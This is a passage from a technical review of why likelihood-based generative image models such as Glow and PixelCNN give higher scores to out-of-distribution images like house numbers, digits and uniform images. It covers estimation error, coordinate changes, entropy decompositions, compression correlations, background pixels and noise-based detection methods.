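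$$e^{-3072 \times 10^2/2} \approx 10^{-66{,}700}$$

times the peak density of the noise. Typical noisy training images have densities of about $10^{-667}$ times the same peak, divided among the images in the distribution. A low-density test would still work almost perfectly unless the distribution contained an astronomical number of distinct images.

In practice, therefore, how high the true density is at the unfamiliar images matters much more than whether it is exactly zero. Some overlap is plausible in other applications. Le Lan and Dinh note that people often treat anomalies as rare events within the data distribution. For example, a faulty product on an assembly line comes from the same process as the sound ones.

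### The training cost of a narrow peak

For estimation error to be the cause, training must leave large errors in the density at unfamiliar images while the model remains a good generator. Such errors can cost very little, as in the clothing model altered to output a black image once in every hundred samples. More generally, start with a model that has density $p$ and move a fraction $\delta$ of its mass to a region $R$ of volume $V$ that contains no training images. If the mass spreads evenly over the region, the new density is

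$$p'(x) = (1-\delta)\,p(x)+\frac{\delta}{V}\,\mathbf{1}[x\in R],$$

where the last factor is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The density at each training image falls by a factor of $1-\delta$, so the average log-likelihood falls by exactly $-\log(1-\delta)$. If the region contained some training images, the loss would be smaller. The density inside the region is at least $\delta/V$, which grows without limit as the region shrinks, but the loss stays the same.

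Moving one millionth of the mass raises the loss by about 0.0000014 bits per image, or less than a tenth of a bit over FashionMNIST's 60,000 training images. At the measured training average of 2.902 BPD, the total loss on those images is about 137 million bits. The moved mass would be more than enough to give the all-black image its measured score.

A model could also give high scores to a much larger set of images. At 1.833 BPD, one image has a probability of about $2^{-1437}$, so a total probability of about one billionth is enough to give this score to $2^{1407}$ different images. Setting that much aside would raise the training loss by roughly a billionth of a bit per training image. Lowering these scores would therefore improve the maximum-likelihood objective by almost nothing.

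Zhang and colleagues give a discrete version. The true distribution is uniform over a million elements, so each has a log-probability of −13.8155. They then move just enough probability to a separate, smaller set to make each of its elements more probable than any element of the true set. With 10,000 elements in the smaller set, the average log-probability of real data falls to −13.8255, and the model generates one of those elements about once in a hundred samples. With 100 elements, the average falls only to −13.8156, and the model generates one of them about once in ten thousand samples. The smaller the set, the harder the error is to notice from either the samples or the likelihood of held-out data.

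They suggest that real image datasets could have this difference in size, because many more combinations of pixels form textures than smooth surfaces. As an extreme example, only 256 of the $256^{784}$ possible 28 × 28 greyscale images are a single uniform shade.

A model trained by maximum likelihood, like the single Gaussian that Theis and colleagues fitted to data from several Gaussians, must cover all of the data but loses little likelihood by also covering empty space. Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours models that are too spread out when data is limited.

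Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Local Support Learning*, a paper about language models that forget old abilities when they learn new ones. The data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two candidate densities both equal 0.9 over that range. The first places the remaining tenth of its mass between 2 and 6, at a density of 0.025, and the second places it between 7 and 8, at a density of 0.1. The two have identical likelihoods on every possible training set. But if inputs with a density below 0.05 are rejected, the first density excludes everything away from the data, while the second lets through everything between 7 and 8. Maximizing likelihood therefore does not favor either density, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the data. Ben-Kish and colleagues note that the true density would fit better than either, so the example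 applies where the model cannot reach a perfect fit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a network must give digits high likelihoods to model clothing well. They trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST five times normally and five times with a penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits. The penalty raised the average AUROC for detecting digits from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a distribution that fits clothing almost as well and gives digits low likelihoods.

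This experiment shows that the data and the network's capacity do not force digits to score highly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the usual high scores to the combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training. Because the experiment used digits during training, it is not a general method for detecting unfamiliar images. It also does not reveal the true density of digits, because a detector can improve when its model becomes less accurate.

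The calculation does not explain why the high densities appear where they do. Training barely penalizes a narrow peak away from the data, but it does not reward one either. If models placed such peaks at random, the peaks would almost never fall on digits, house numbers or uniform images. Their locations must therefore depend on something about those images or about how the networks process images.

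### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh give a different reason to doubt density scores, one that applies even with unlimited data and a perfect model. The same picture can be described numerically in many ways. If two descriptions contain the same information, they argue, a detector should give the same result for both. They therefore propose that a detector's results should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, but results based on density scores can.

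A single pixel is enough to show it. Let $x$ be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that the true density is $p_X(x) = 2(1-x)$, which is highest at black. Now describe the same pixel by $y=\sqrt{x}$. Since $x=y^2$, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(y^2)\times 2y = 4y(1-y^2).$$

The table follows a nearly black pixel and a dark grey one.

| Brightness $x$ | Density of $x$ | Square root $y$ | Density of $y$ |
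|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.396 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The nearly black pixel has the higher density when $x$ describes it and the lower density when $y$ does. The probabilities are the same in both cases. The brightness is 0.01 or less with probability 1.99%, which is also the probability that $y$ is 0.1 or less. But the square root spreads out the darkest values, which lowers their density and moves the peak from black to a brightness of one third.

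The effect multiplies across the pixels of an image. If every pixel in a 28 × 28 image has a brightness of 0.01, taking the square root of each brightness multiplies the image's density by $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$. An image with a brightness of 0.25 everywhere keeps the same density.

Some coordinates remove the ranking altogether. For the single pixel, $u=2x-x^2$ is the probability of a brightness no greater than $x$, and its density is 1 everywhere from 0 to 1. Le Lan and Dinh describe a similar transformation for many pixels, which replaces each value with its cumulative probability given the previous values. Every image then has the same density, so a low-density test cannot rank any image above another, and a typicality test accepts them all.

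They also prove that a change to just one coordinate can produce almost any ranking. Let $s(x)$ be a continuous score that always stays above some positive number. They leave the first $D-1$ coordinates alone and replace the last with

$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\ldots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\ldots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

This stretches the space around $x$ by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$. Dividing the old density by this factor gives a new density of exactly $s(x)$. We can therefore choose $s$ to give the black image the lowest density instead of the highest.

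The problem remains even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh show how to exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged. They first transform the distribution into a uniform one, then twist a small region that contains both points. The twist swaps the points by a half-turn and fades to nothing at the edge of the region. It preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first transformation restores the original distribution. Knowing that a flow turns the data into perfect Gaussian noise is therefore not enough to determine which images it places near the centre.

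### How far integer pixels answer the objection

Unlike densities, the probabilities of integer images do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Renaming the 256 pixel values leaves every image's probability unchanged, as long as no two values get the same name. PixelCNN models these probabilities and still ranks the datasets in the wrong order, so the choice of coordinates cannot fully explain the failure.

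The answer also covers much of the evidence from flows, whose scores estimate a lower bound on the probability of an image's unit cube. A change of coordinates would bend the cube and alter the density inside it, but not its probability. The BPD figures use a consistent pixel scale, so they describe stored images more closely than an arbitrary density would. Only the gap between the bound and the probability still depends on how the density varies within the cube.

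Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not directly apply to discrete data, but they argue that someone still has to decide how to divide the possible inputs into discrete values. Rounding can change this division. For example, suppose a program takes the square root of each brightness and rescales the result to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The original values 253 and 254 both become 254, so their probabilities add together. At the dark end, 0 and 1 become 0 and 16, and the values between them are unused.

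One of their examples shows how such choices affect what counts as unusual. They generate coloured pixels that are nearly all very dark, with an occasional white one and an even rarer dark grey one. The dark pixels are spread over 1,000 slightly different shades, each with a probability of about one in a thousand. White is about as probable as each of those shades, and dark grey has a probability of one in ten thousand. A low-probability test flags the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones, although a viewer would probably pick out the white ones. If the 1,000 dark shades counted as a single colour, that colour would be about a thousand times more probable than white.

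The probabilities of integer pixel values therefore depend on the choice of resolution, colour encoding and rounding. This seriously limits any claim that probability measures how normal a picture looks. It explains the experiments less well, because they held those choices fixed for each model. An explanation based on coordinates would still have to show why the usual pixel values lead to higher densities for the simpler dataset.

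### Where the arguments conflict

Zhang and colleagues believe that the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at images of house numbers, such as those in SVHN, but Zhang and Wischik see no reason to expect a low density there. They cite the suggestion by Nalisnick and colleagues that SVHN lies inside CIFAR-10 statistically, with a similar mean and less variation. The Gaussian example shows that Zhang and Wischik's view is consistent, but it cannot show that the view is correct without the true density of CIFAR-10.

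Le Lan and Dinh reach a different conclusion from Zhang and colleagues largely because they start from different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive for every possible input, in which case a change of coordinates can reverse any ranking. Zhang and colleagues reply that an image with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so no such change can raise it above the training images.

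A bad fit and a high true density could both contribute to the same measurement. The true density of house-number images might be above the CIFAR-10 average, and a model might still overestimate it. A model can also fit well overall and still make large errors on unfamiliar images because, as Kamkari and colleagues argue, the errors can be confined to a set of small volume.

The authors agree more closely on what a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues show that no test has an advantage without limits on the possible alternatives. Zhang and Wischik specify an alternative and use the density ratio. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend ratios, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. For the pixel described by $x$ or $y$, that factor is $2y$.

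## Analysis and correlation: why simpler images score higher

Uniform colours, handwritten digits and house numbers all look simpler than the training images they outscore. To explain the higher scores by simplicity, researchers have to define "simpler" and show how simplicity raises density. They have tried defining it as low variance in pixel values, low entropy, a small compressed file or a large area of black background.

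### The latent and volume terms of Glow

For the ordinary Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the volume term separately from the latent term, the log-density of the noise. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope. But the volume term was higher for house numbers, by enough to give them the higher overall density.

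Nalisnick and colleagues had another reason to suspect the volume term. During training, it rewards the network for reacting strongly to small changes in the pixels, whereas many older training methods penalize such sensitivity.

To test this suspicion, they built a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers shift their inputs but don't scale them. The layers that mix the colour channels still change the volume, but by the same amount for every image. SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10. Because the volume terms were equal, the whole difference had to come from the latent term, which had been slightly higher for CIFAR-10 in the ordinary model.

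The reversal therefore does not require the volume term. The split between the two terms can also change while the densities stay the same. For example, an extra final step in a flow can move individual noise points closer to zero or farther from it while leaving the Gaussian distribution of the noise unchanged. Every image keeps its density, but part of its score moves from one term to the other.

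However, a constant-volume model can produce only a limited gap. The latent term is highest when the noise is zero. If the noise for training images lies at the usual distance of $\sqrt{3072}$ from zero, moving it to zero adds 1,536 nats, or 0.72 BPD, so no image could score better than the training average by more than that. In the ordinary Glow model, house numbers scored better than CIFAR-10 test images by 1.075 BPD, and the uniform grey image scored better than those test images by 2.875 BPD. The constant-volume experiment explains how the ranking can reverse without the volume term, but not why the gap in ordinary Glow is so large.

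### Variance around a shared mean

Nalisnick and colleagues used the constant-volume model to derive an approximate condition for one dataset to outscore another. Near a reference image $x_0$, the log-density is roughly

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{\top}(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^{\top}B\,(x-x_0),$$

where $g$ contains the slopes of the log-density at $x_0$ and $B$ contains its second derivatives, which describe how it curves. Averaging this expression over an unfamiliar distribution $q$ and over the training distribution $p^*$, then subtracting, gives

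$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx g^{\top}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[x]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left[B\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right].$$

Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ contain the average squares and products of the pixels' deviations from $x_0$. If both distributions have the mean $x_0$, these are their covariance matrices and the slope term disappears. The remaining term depends on how the log-density curves and how widely each dataset varies.

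For constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues simplify the second term to a sum over the three colour channels. They add up the variances of the pixel values at all 1,024 positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The totals for the three channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

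where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each $\alpha$ depends on the weights that mix the channels. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever those weights are. The sign would be the same for any log-concave latent distribution.

The formula fits several of the measurements. If the advantage does not depend on the particular weights, neither stopping training early nor averaging five models should remove it. The formula also gives the same ranking whichever dataset the model was trained on, as Glow did. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the means of ImageNet, the CIFAR datasets and SVHN nearly overlap. ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and under the ImageNet model, the datasets with lower variance have higher likelihoods.

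They also tested the prediction by moving all the pixel values in colour images towards 128, which makes the images greyer and reduces the variance of the dataset. This raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Moving the values all the way to 128 turns every image into the uniform grey image that scored 0.589 BPD.

The claim that SVHN scores higher for any parameters holds only for the approximation. The simplified formula includes the weights that mix the channels but omits the neural networks that calculate the shifts in the coupling layers. More generally, a narrower distribution with the same mean scores higher only if the log-density curves downwards at that mean. If a model has two peaks with a valley between them, images concentrated in the valley score poorly despite their low variance.

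The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are also only approximately equal. Nalisnick and colleagues report that they differ by less than 38 grey levels for every pixel value. In a density that falls off symmetrically around the CIFAR-10 mean, a difference of about 28 grey levels between the means would cancel the average benefit of SVHN's lower variance in the first colour channel. The assumption of equal means may therefore fail at some pixels, even if it works reasonably well overall.

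### Uniform colours and the all-black image

Low variance at each pixel does not explain all the high scores for uniform images. Serrà and colleagues tested randomly coloured uniform images whose pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 255 across the set. On the scale used above, their total variance is about 85 for each colour channel, higher than in CIFAR-10. The simplified formula therefore predicts that these images score below CIFAR-10 images, but they scored far above them.

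The general formula can explain this because it also includes the covariances between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the training images each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum varies a lot but their difference varies very little, so a Gaussian fitted to them gives low density to pairs that differ. The squared distance from the mean, adjusted for the variances and correlation, averages 2 for training pairs but only 1.47 for pairs of identical pixels with variance 1.4. The identical pairs score higher, even though each pixel varies more, because their two pixels never differ.

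Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so smooth images get the same kind of advantage. But a Gaussian's log-density at its peak is only 0.72 BPD higher than the average for its own samples, so this effect is also much too small to explain the measured gap for uniform grey.

The argument works even less well for the all-black image, because the FashionMNIST mean is not black, whereas the CIFAR-10 mean is close to uniform grey. If $x_0$ is the average clothing image, the slope term no longer disappears, and its value depends on the trained network. Reducing the variance of clothing images around their mean would also make them look more like that mean, not more like black. The approximation therefore doesn't explain why the density would be highest at black.

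### Separating entropy from poor fit

The formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use to split an average log-likelihood into entropy and KL divergence does not require equal means or a smooth density. In terms of compression, the entropy of an unfamiliar distribution $q$ is the number of bits that even the best code for $q$ would need on average. The KL divergence from $q$ to the model $P_\theta$ is the number of extra bits needed because the code suits the model's distribution instead. Applying the formula to $q$ and to the training distribution $p$, then subtracting, gives

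$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log P_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log P_\theta] = \mathbb{H}[p]-\mathbb{H}[q]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

A positive result means that the unfamiliar images score higher.

For the all-black image, $q$ gives probability 1 to a single image. Its entropy is zero because there is no uncertainty about which image will appear. If we treat the measured score as the exact negative log-probability, the KL divergence is 266 bits. For clothing, the entropy and the KL divergence together come to 2,319 bits. The gap is therefore

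$$2{,}319-0-266 = 2{,}053 \text{ bits},$$

the same as the difference between the measured scores.

The table applies the formula to other inputs scored by the FashionMNIST Glow model. The figures are in bits per image and are calculated from the published averages.

| Inputs | Entropy | KL divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The all-black image | 0 | 266 | 266 |
| One particular clothing image with an average score | 0 | 2,319 | 2,319 |
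| MNIST digits | at most 989 | at least 448 | 1,437 |
| Random pixels | 6,272 | 538 | 6,810 |

The Glow model trained on MNIST digits averaged 1.262 BPD, or 989 bits per image. An average score cannot be lower than the entropy, so the digits have an entropy of at most 989 bits. The clothing model averaged 1,437 bits on the digits, at least 448 more than their entropy.

The first two rows show why the formula does not identify the cause of the high score. Any single image, whether it is black, a shirt or one fixed pattern of noise, has zero entropy, so its KL divergence equals its score. If the model had given the black image 5,000 bits, the formula would still hold, because the KL divergence would also be 5,000 bits.

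Entropy is more informative about whole datasets, because it sets a minimum for their average score. No model can average less than 6,272 bits on random pixels, but a model can average far less on digits. The model here averages 2,319 bits on clothing and 989 on digits, so clothing must have higher entropy than digits unless the model uses more than 1,330 unnecessary bits per clothing image. This supports Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's view that entropy contributes to the reversal. They did not measure the datasets' entropies, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

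But low entropy only makes a good score possible. The clothing model could have needed thousands of extra bits for each digit, and it still isn't clear why it needed so few. The reason must be something digits share with clothing images, or with images in general.

Unfamiliar images can also score higher than training images on average without scoring higher in most individual comparisons. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the unfamiliar image scores higher. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the unfamiliar image's score minus the training image's score across random pairs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. If $\mu$ is positive, the unfamiliar image scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. This lower bound is 75% when $\mu = 2\sigma$ and about 89% when $\mu = 3\sigma$.

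### Compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues measured the simplicity of each image by compressing it losslessly and dividing the compressed size by the number of pixel values, which gave a figure in bits per dimension, like BPD. An ideal measure would be the image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, but no algorithm can calculate this for every image. The compressed size gives an upper limit on it.

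They compared these sizes with log-likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++ across all their datasets, using PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF as compressors. The correlations ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Images that compressed to smaller files therefore tended to have higher likelihoods, and the choice of compressor made little difference.

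A strong correlation is less surprising because a generative model's negative log-likelihood is a code length. PNG is not trained on CIFAR-10, but it relies on nearby pixels tending to be similar. The correlation suggests that much of a CIFAR-10 model's score also depends on regularities shared by most images.

The figures combine very different datasets, from uniform colours to random pixels, and such extremes can produce a strong overall correlation even if the relationship within each dataset is weak. On a single pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ranking images by PNG size, with larger files counted as less familiar, gave an AUROC of 0.077. Likelihood gave 0.083 with both models, so file size alone reproduced almost the entire reversal.

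Traffic sign images usually compressed to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of about 0.36, yet both models gave them lower likelihoods on average, with AUROCs of about 0.6. CelebA faces showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.414 for file size and about 0.62 for likelihood. The models had therefore learned something about CIFAR-10 that partly outweighed the simplicity of these images.

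Serrà and colleagues also changed the complexity of images directly. They divided random-pixel images into square blocks, replaced each block with its average colour, and scored the results with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, so the images ranged from full noise to a single colour. Likelihood rose steadily as the blocks became larger.

They attribute the rise to lower complexity, but averaging also reduces contrast. Random pixel values have a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels, and averaging over a 32 × 32 block reduces it to about 2.3, so the largest blocks produced nearly uniform medium grey images. Like the greying experiment, this one lowers contrast, so it cannot separate the effect of contrast from that of complexity. The randomly coloured uniform images are better evidence that simplicity raises the score, because they scored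 highest even though their values still covered the whole range.

### Black background pixels

Black has an advantage over other uniform colours in a model trained on FashionMNIST. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a PixelCNN++ on these clothing images and found the usual reversal, in which digits score higher than clothing (AUROC 0.091). The proportion of black (zero-valued) pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood.

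An autoregressive model makes it possible to see where this correlation comes from, because its log-likelihood is a sum over pixels. Ren and colleagues divide the sum into background and object:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{object}}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the pixels before pixel $i$. They mapped the contribution of each pixel for a sample of clothing and digit images. In both datasets, background pixels had the highest log-likelihoods and dominated the total.

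Most of the area around a garment is black, so after several black pixels the model can confidently predict another. If it gives black a probability of 0.97, a black pixel takes about 0.04 bits to encode. Inside a garment, many shades are plausible. If the model gives the actual shade a probability of 1 in 32, the pixel takes 5 bits.

Suppose each background pixel takes 0.05 bits to encode and each clothing pixel takes 5. A digit's strokes look nothing like cloth, so suppose each stroke pixel takes 8 bits.

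| Image | Black pixels | Other pixels | Total cost | BPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | 392 | 392 | 1,980 bits | 2.53 |
| Digit | 627 | 157 | 1,287 bits | 1.64 |
| All black | 784 | 0 | 39 bits | 0.05 |

Each stroke pixel is harder for the model to predict than a clothing pixel, but the digit still scores higher because it has fewer stroke pixels than the clothing image has clothing pixels. An all-black image has no hard-to-predict pixels.

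The measured score of 0.339 BPD for the all-black image is higher than in this example. Black is easy to predict near the edges but harder in the middle, where a garment would usually be. The probability Glow gives a stored image factors into one probability per pixel, even though Glow does not predict pixels one at a time. If the measured score is exact, the geometric mean of these 784 probabilities is about 0.79 for the all-black image and 0.13 for an average clothing image.

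If someone generated an image one pixel at a time from these probabilities, black would usually be a likely choice for the next pixel, but a garment would almost always begin at some point.

If compressibility alone determined the score, all uniform images would score equally, so comparing black images with medium grey ones helps to separate its effect from that of the background. Xiao, Yan and Amit trained a PixelCNN on FashionMNIST, and it gave uniform images of random shades lower scores than clothing. This fits an explanation based on black backgrounds better than one based on simplicity alone. Their Glow model gave the same images higher scores than clothing, which suggests that Glow gives high scores to uniform images more generally.

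Black pixels cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because most of its photographs don't have black backgrounds. Ren and colleagues use "background" more broadly, to mean statistics that many inputs share and that don't identify what an input is. They found a similar effect in DNA when they trained a network on sequences of 250 bases from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The AUROC for likelihood was 0.626, only a little better than guessing.

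The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on its proportion of G and C bases, which varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unfamiliar sequence with a favourable proportion could score well even if it lacked the patterns that identify the familiar bacteria. A common, easily predicted feature can therefore dominate the likelihood even in DNA, which has no brightness or smooth areas.

### Densities estimated for GANs

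All the models above were trained to give high likelihood, or a bound on it, to their training data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use a different method. A generator network turns random numbers $z$ into images, while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. A GAN does not provide a likelihood, so Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, estimated one. They assumed that each image is the generator's output $G(z)$ plus Gaussian noise:

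$$p(x) = \int p_\sigma(x \mid G(z))\,p(z)\,dz.$$

They approximated this integral with annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from random values of $z$ to values that reproduce the given image. One of their GANs, a StyleGAN-XL trained on photographs of birds, gave higher estimated densities to house numbers and single-colour images than to test photographs of birds. Among photographs of herons, the highest-density ones had large flat areas and low contrast. Density also fell as variation within small patches of an image increased.

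If these densities are meaningful, maximum-likelihood training is not necessary for the effect. But the added noise may favour flat images. With Gaussian noise, an image scores well if the generator can produce something close to it, pixel by pixel. Flat images are easy to match because they lack the many edges and textures that a generator can get slightly wrong in a detailed photograph. In a separate test, Friedman and Weiss found that the bird GAN reproduced single-colour images more accurately than photographs from its own training distribution.

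The estimated densities also modeled the data poorly. StyleGAN-XL averaged 7.27 BPD on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Glow and 8 for a uniform distribution over all images. Flat images score highly under this way of assigning densities to a GAN, but this result is weaker evidence about the distribution the GAN samples from.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

If low entropy lets unfamiliar images score highly, adding random noise to them should lower their likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let $Q'$ be the distribution of unfamiliar images after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of their $d$ values. The advantage of the training distribution $P$ is then

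$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{H}[Q']-\mathbb{H}[P]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q'\,\|\,P_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so dropping the first one leaves a lower bound. The entropy power inequality, a standard result about sums of independent variables, then gives a minimum for the entropy of the noisy images:

$$\mathbb{H}[Q'] \ge \frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2\mathbb{H}[Q]/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right).$$

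Substituting this minimum gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \ge \frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2\mathbb{H}[Q]/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-\mathbb{H}[P]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The right-hand side increases with $\sigma$. With enough noise, it becomes positive and the training images must have the higher average log-likelihood.

Kim and Yoon tested this by adding noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily and approached 1 once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.01, which is only 2.6 grey levels. Noise of this strength has an entropy of about 3.4 BPD, so no model could average below that on the noisy images. Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow averaged 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images. The entropy of the noise alone is therefore enough to raise the SVHN average to roughly the CIFAR-10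 average, although an AUROC close to 1 requires a larger difference.

In that experiment, Kim and Yoon knew which images were unfamiliar and added noise only to those. A practical detector lacks this information, so they developed Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). A separate image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet, converts the test image and every training image into lists of features. SPEM uses these features to find the test image's highest similarity, $\lambda$, to any training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to the test image, so less similar images receive more noise, and measures the likelihood of the noisy image with the flow.

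The table gives the AUROCs for all ten pairs of datasets. The flow was ResFlow, which builds an invertible function from residual layers. The last column uses the similarity $\lambda$ as the score, without a flow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | SPEM | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
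| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9967 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 | 0.9990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM improved on likelihood for every pair, but similarity alone did at least as well on nine of the ten. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better than similarity alone. Likelihood alone worked fairly well for digits under the FashionMNIST model, with an AUROC of 0.880, so the usual reversal did not appear for that pair. Kim and Yoon had enlarged both sets of images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels.

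A second version of the method measures the test image's similarity, then discards the image and gives the flow only Gaussian noise, with its strength set by the similarity. This version matched or beat SPEM on nine pairs, and Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy has more influence than meaning on the ranking by likelihood. But the strength of the noise is the only information the flow receives about the image. If stronger noise gets a lower likelihood, the flow just turns the similarity score back into a ranking. The result shows how flows respond to noise but doesn't explain why the original house numbers scored highly.

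Kim and Yoon also ran a test with artificial similarity values that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Combining these values with the flow's likelihoods raised the AUROC to 0.82 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 0.78 for CelebA, so the likelihoods added some information. But in all three cases the flow had been trained on SVHN, and its likelihoods without added noise already gave AUROCs above 0.99, so the noise had removed most of the information the flow could have provided.

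Another of their experiments shows that entropy does not fully determine the ranking, even for pure noise. They trained Glow models on several datasets and compared the likelihoods of real images with those of Gaussian noise at different strengths. The model trained on SVHN began to separate the two at lower noise levels than the models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as expected if SVHN has lower entropy. The CelebA model behaved much like the SVHN model, although Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's. They attribute the discrepancy to the KL divergence between the noise and the model, which their theorem does not include.

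## Controlled experiments: how model design changes the scores

Simple images tend to have high likelihoods, but this correlation doesn't show which part of a model is responsible. To find out, several research groups have changed a model's architecture, input or probability distributions and checked whether it still gave higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, or to house numbers than to photographs.

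### How a flow predicts pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied the coupling layers inside RealNVP and Glow. A mask selects the part of the input that a layer changes, $x_{\text{change}}$, and the layer shifts and scales it using the rest, $x_{\text{id}}$:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

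A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A larger $s$ raises the volume term, but it also moves the noise farther from zero, which lowers the density unless $x_{\text{change}}+t$ is close to zero. The density is therefore highest when $-t$ accurately predicts the pixels in $x_{\text{change}}$.

A simplified case shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose one coupling layer turns pixels directly into Gaussian noise, and its prediction errors have a standard deviation of $\tau$ grey levels. The best scaling factor is $1/\tau$, and each pixel then costs an average of

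$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(2\pi e\,\tau^2\right) \text{ bits}.$$

Each pixel takes about 5 bits when the errors are 8 grey levels and 4 bits when they are 4, so halving the error saves one bit per pixel. If the network predicts the stored value perfectly, only the uniform noise from dequantization remains. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 grey levels and takes 0.25 bits.

Glow's score for the all-black image, 0.339 BPD, is close to this figure of 0.25. Glow's many layers could fit uniform noise better than a single Gaussian does, so 0.25 is not a strict minimum. But the measured score is about what we would expect if the model predicted almost every black pixel correctly.

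Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and examined what each layer predicted. Its checkerboard masks hid alternate pixels, so every hidden pixel had visible neighbours. The network predicted the hidden pixels well in both clothing and digits, although it was trained only on clothing. Its scales were especially large in the background and in large patches of one colour, where it could predict, for example, that a pixel surrounded by black would also be black. This may explain why simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, since their neighbouring pixels predict each other better.

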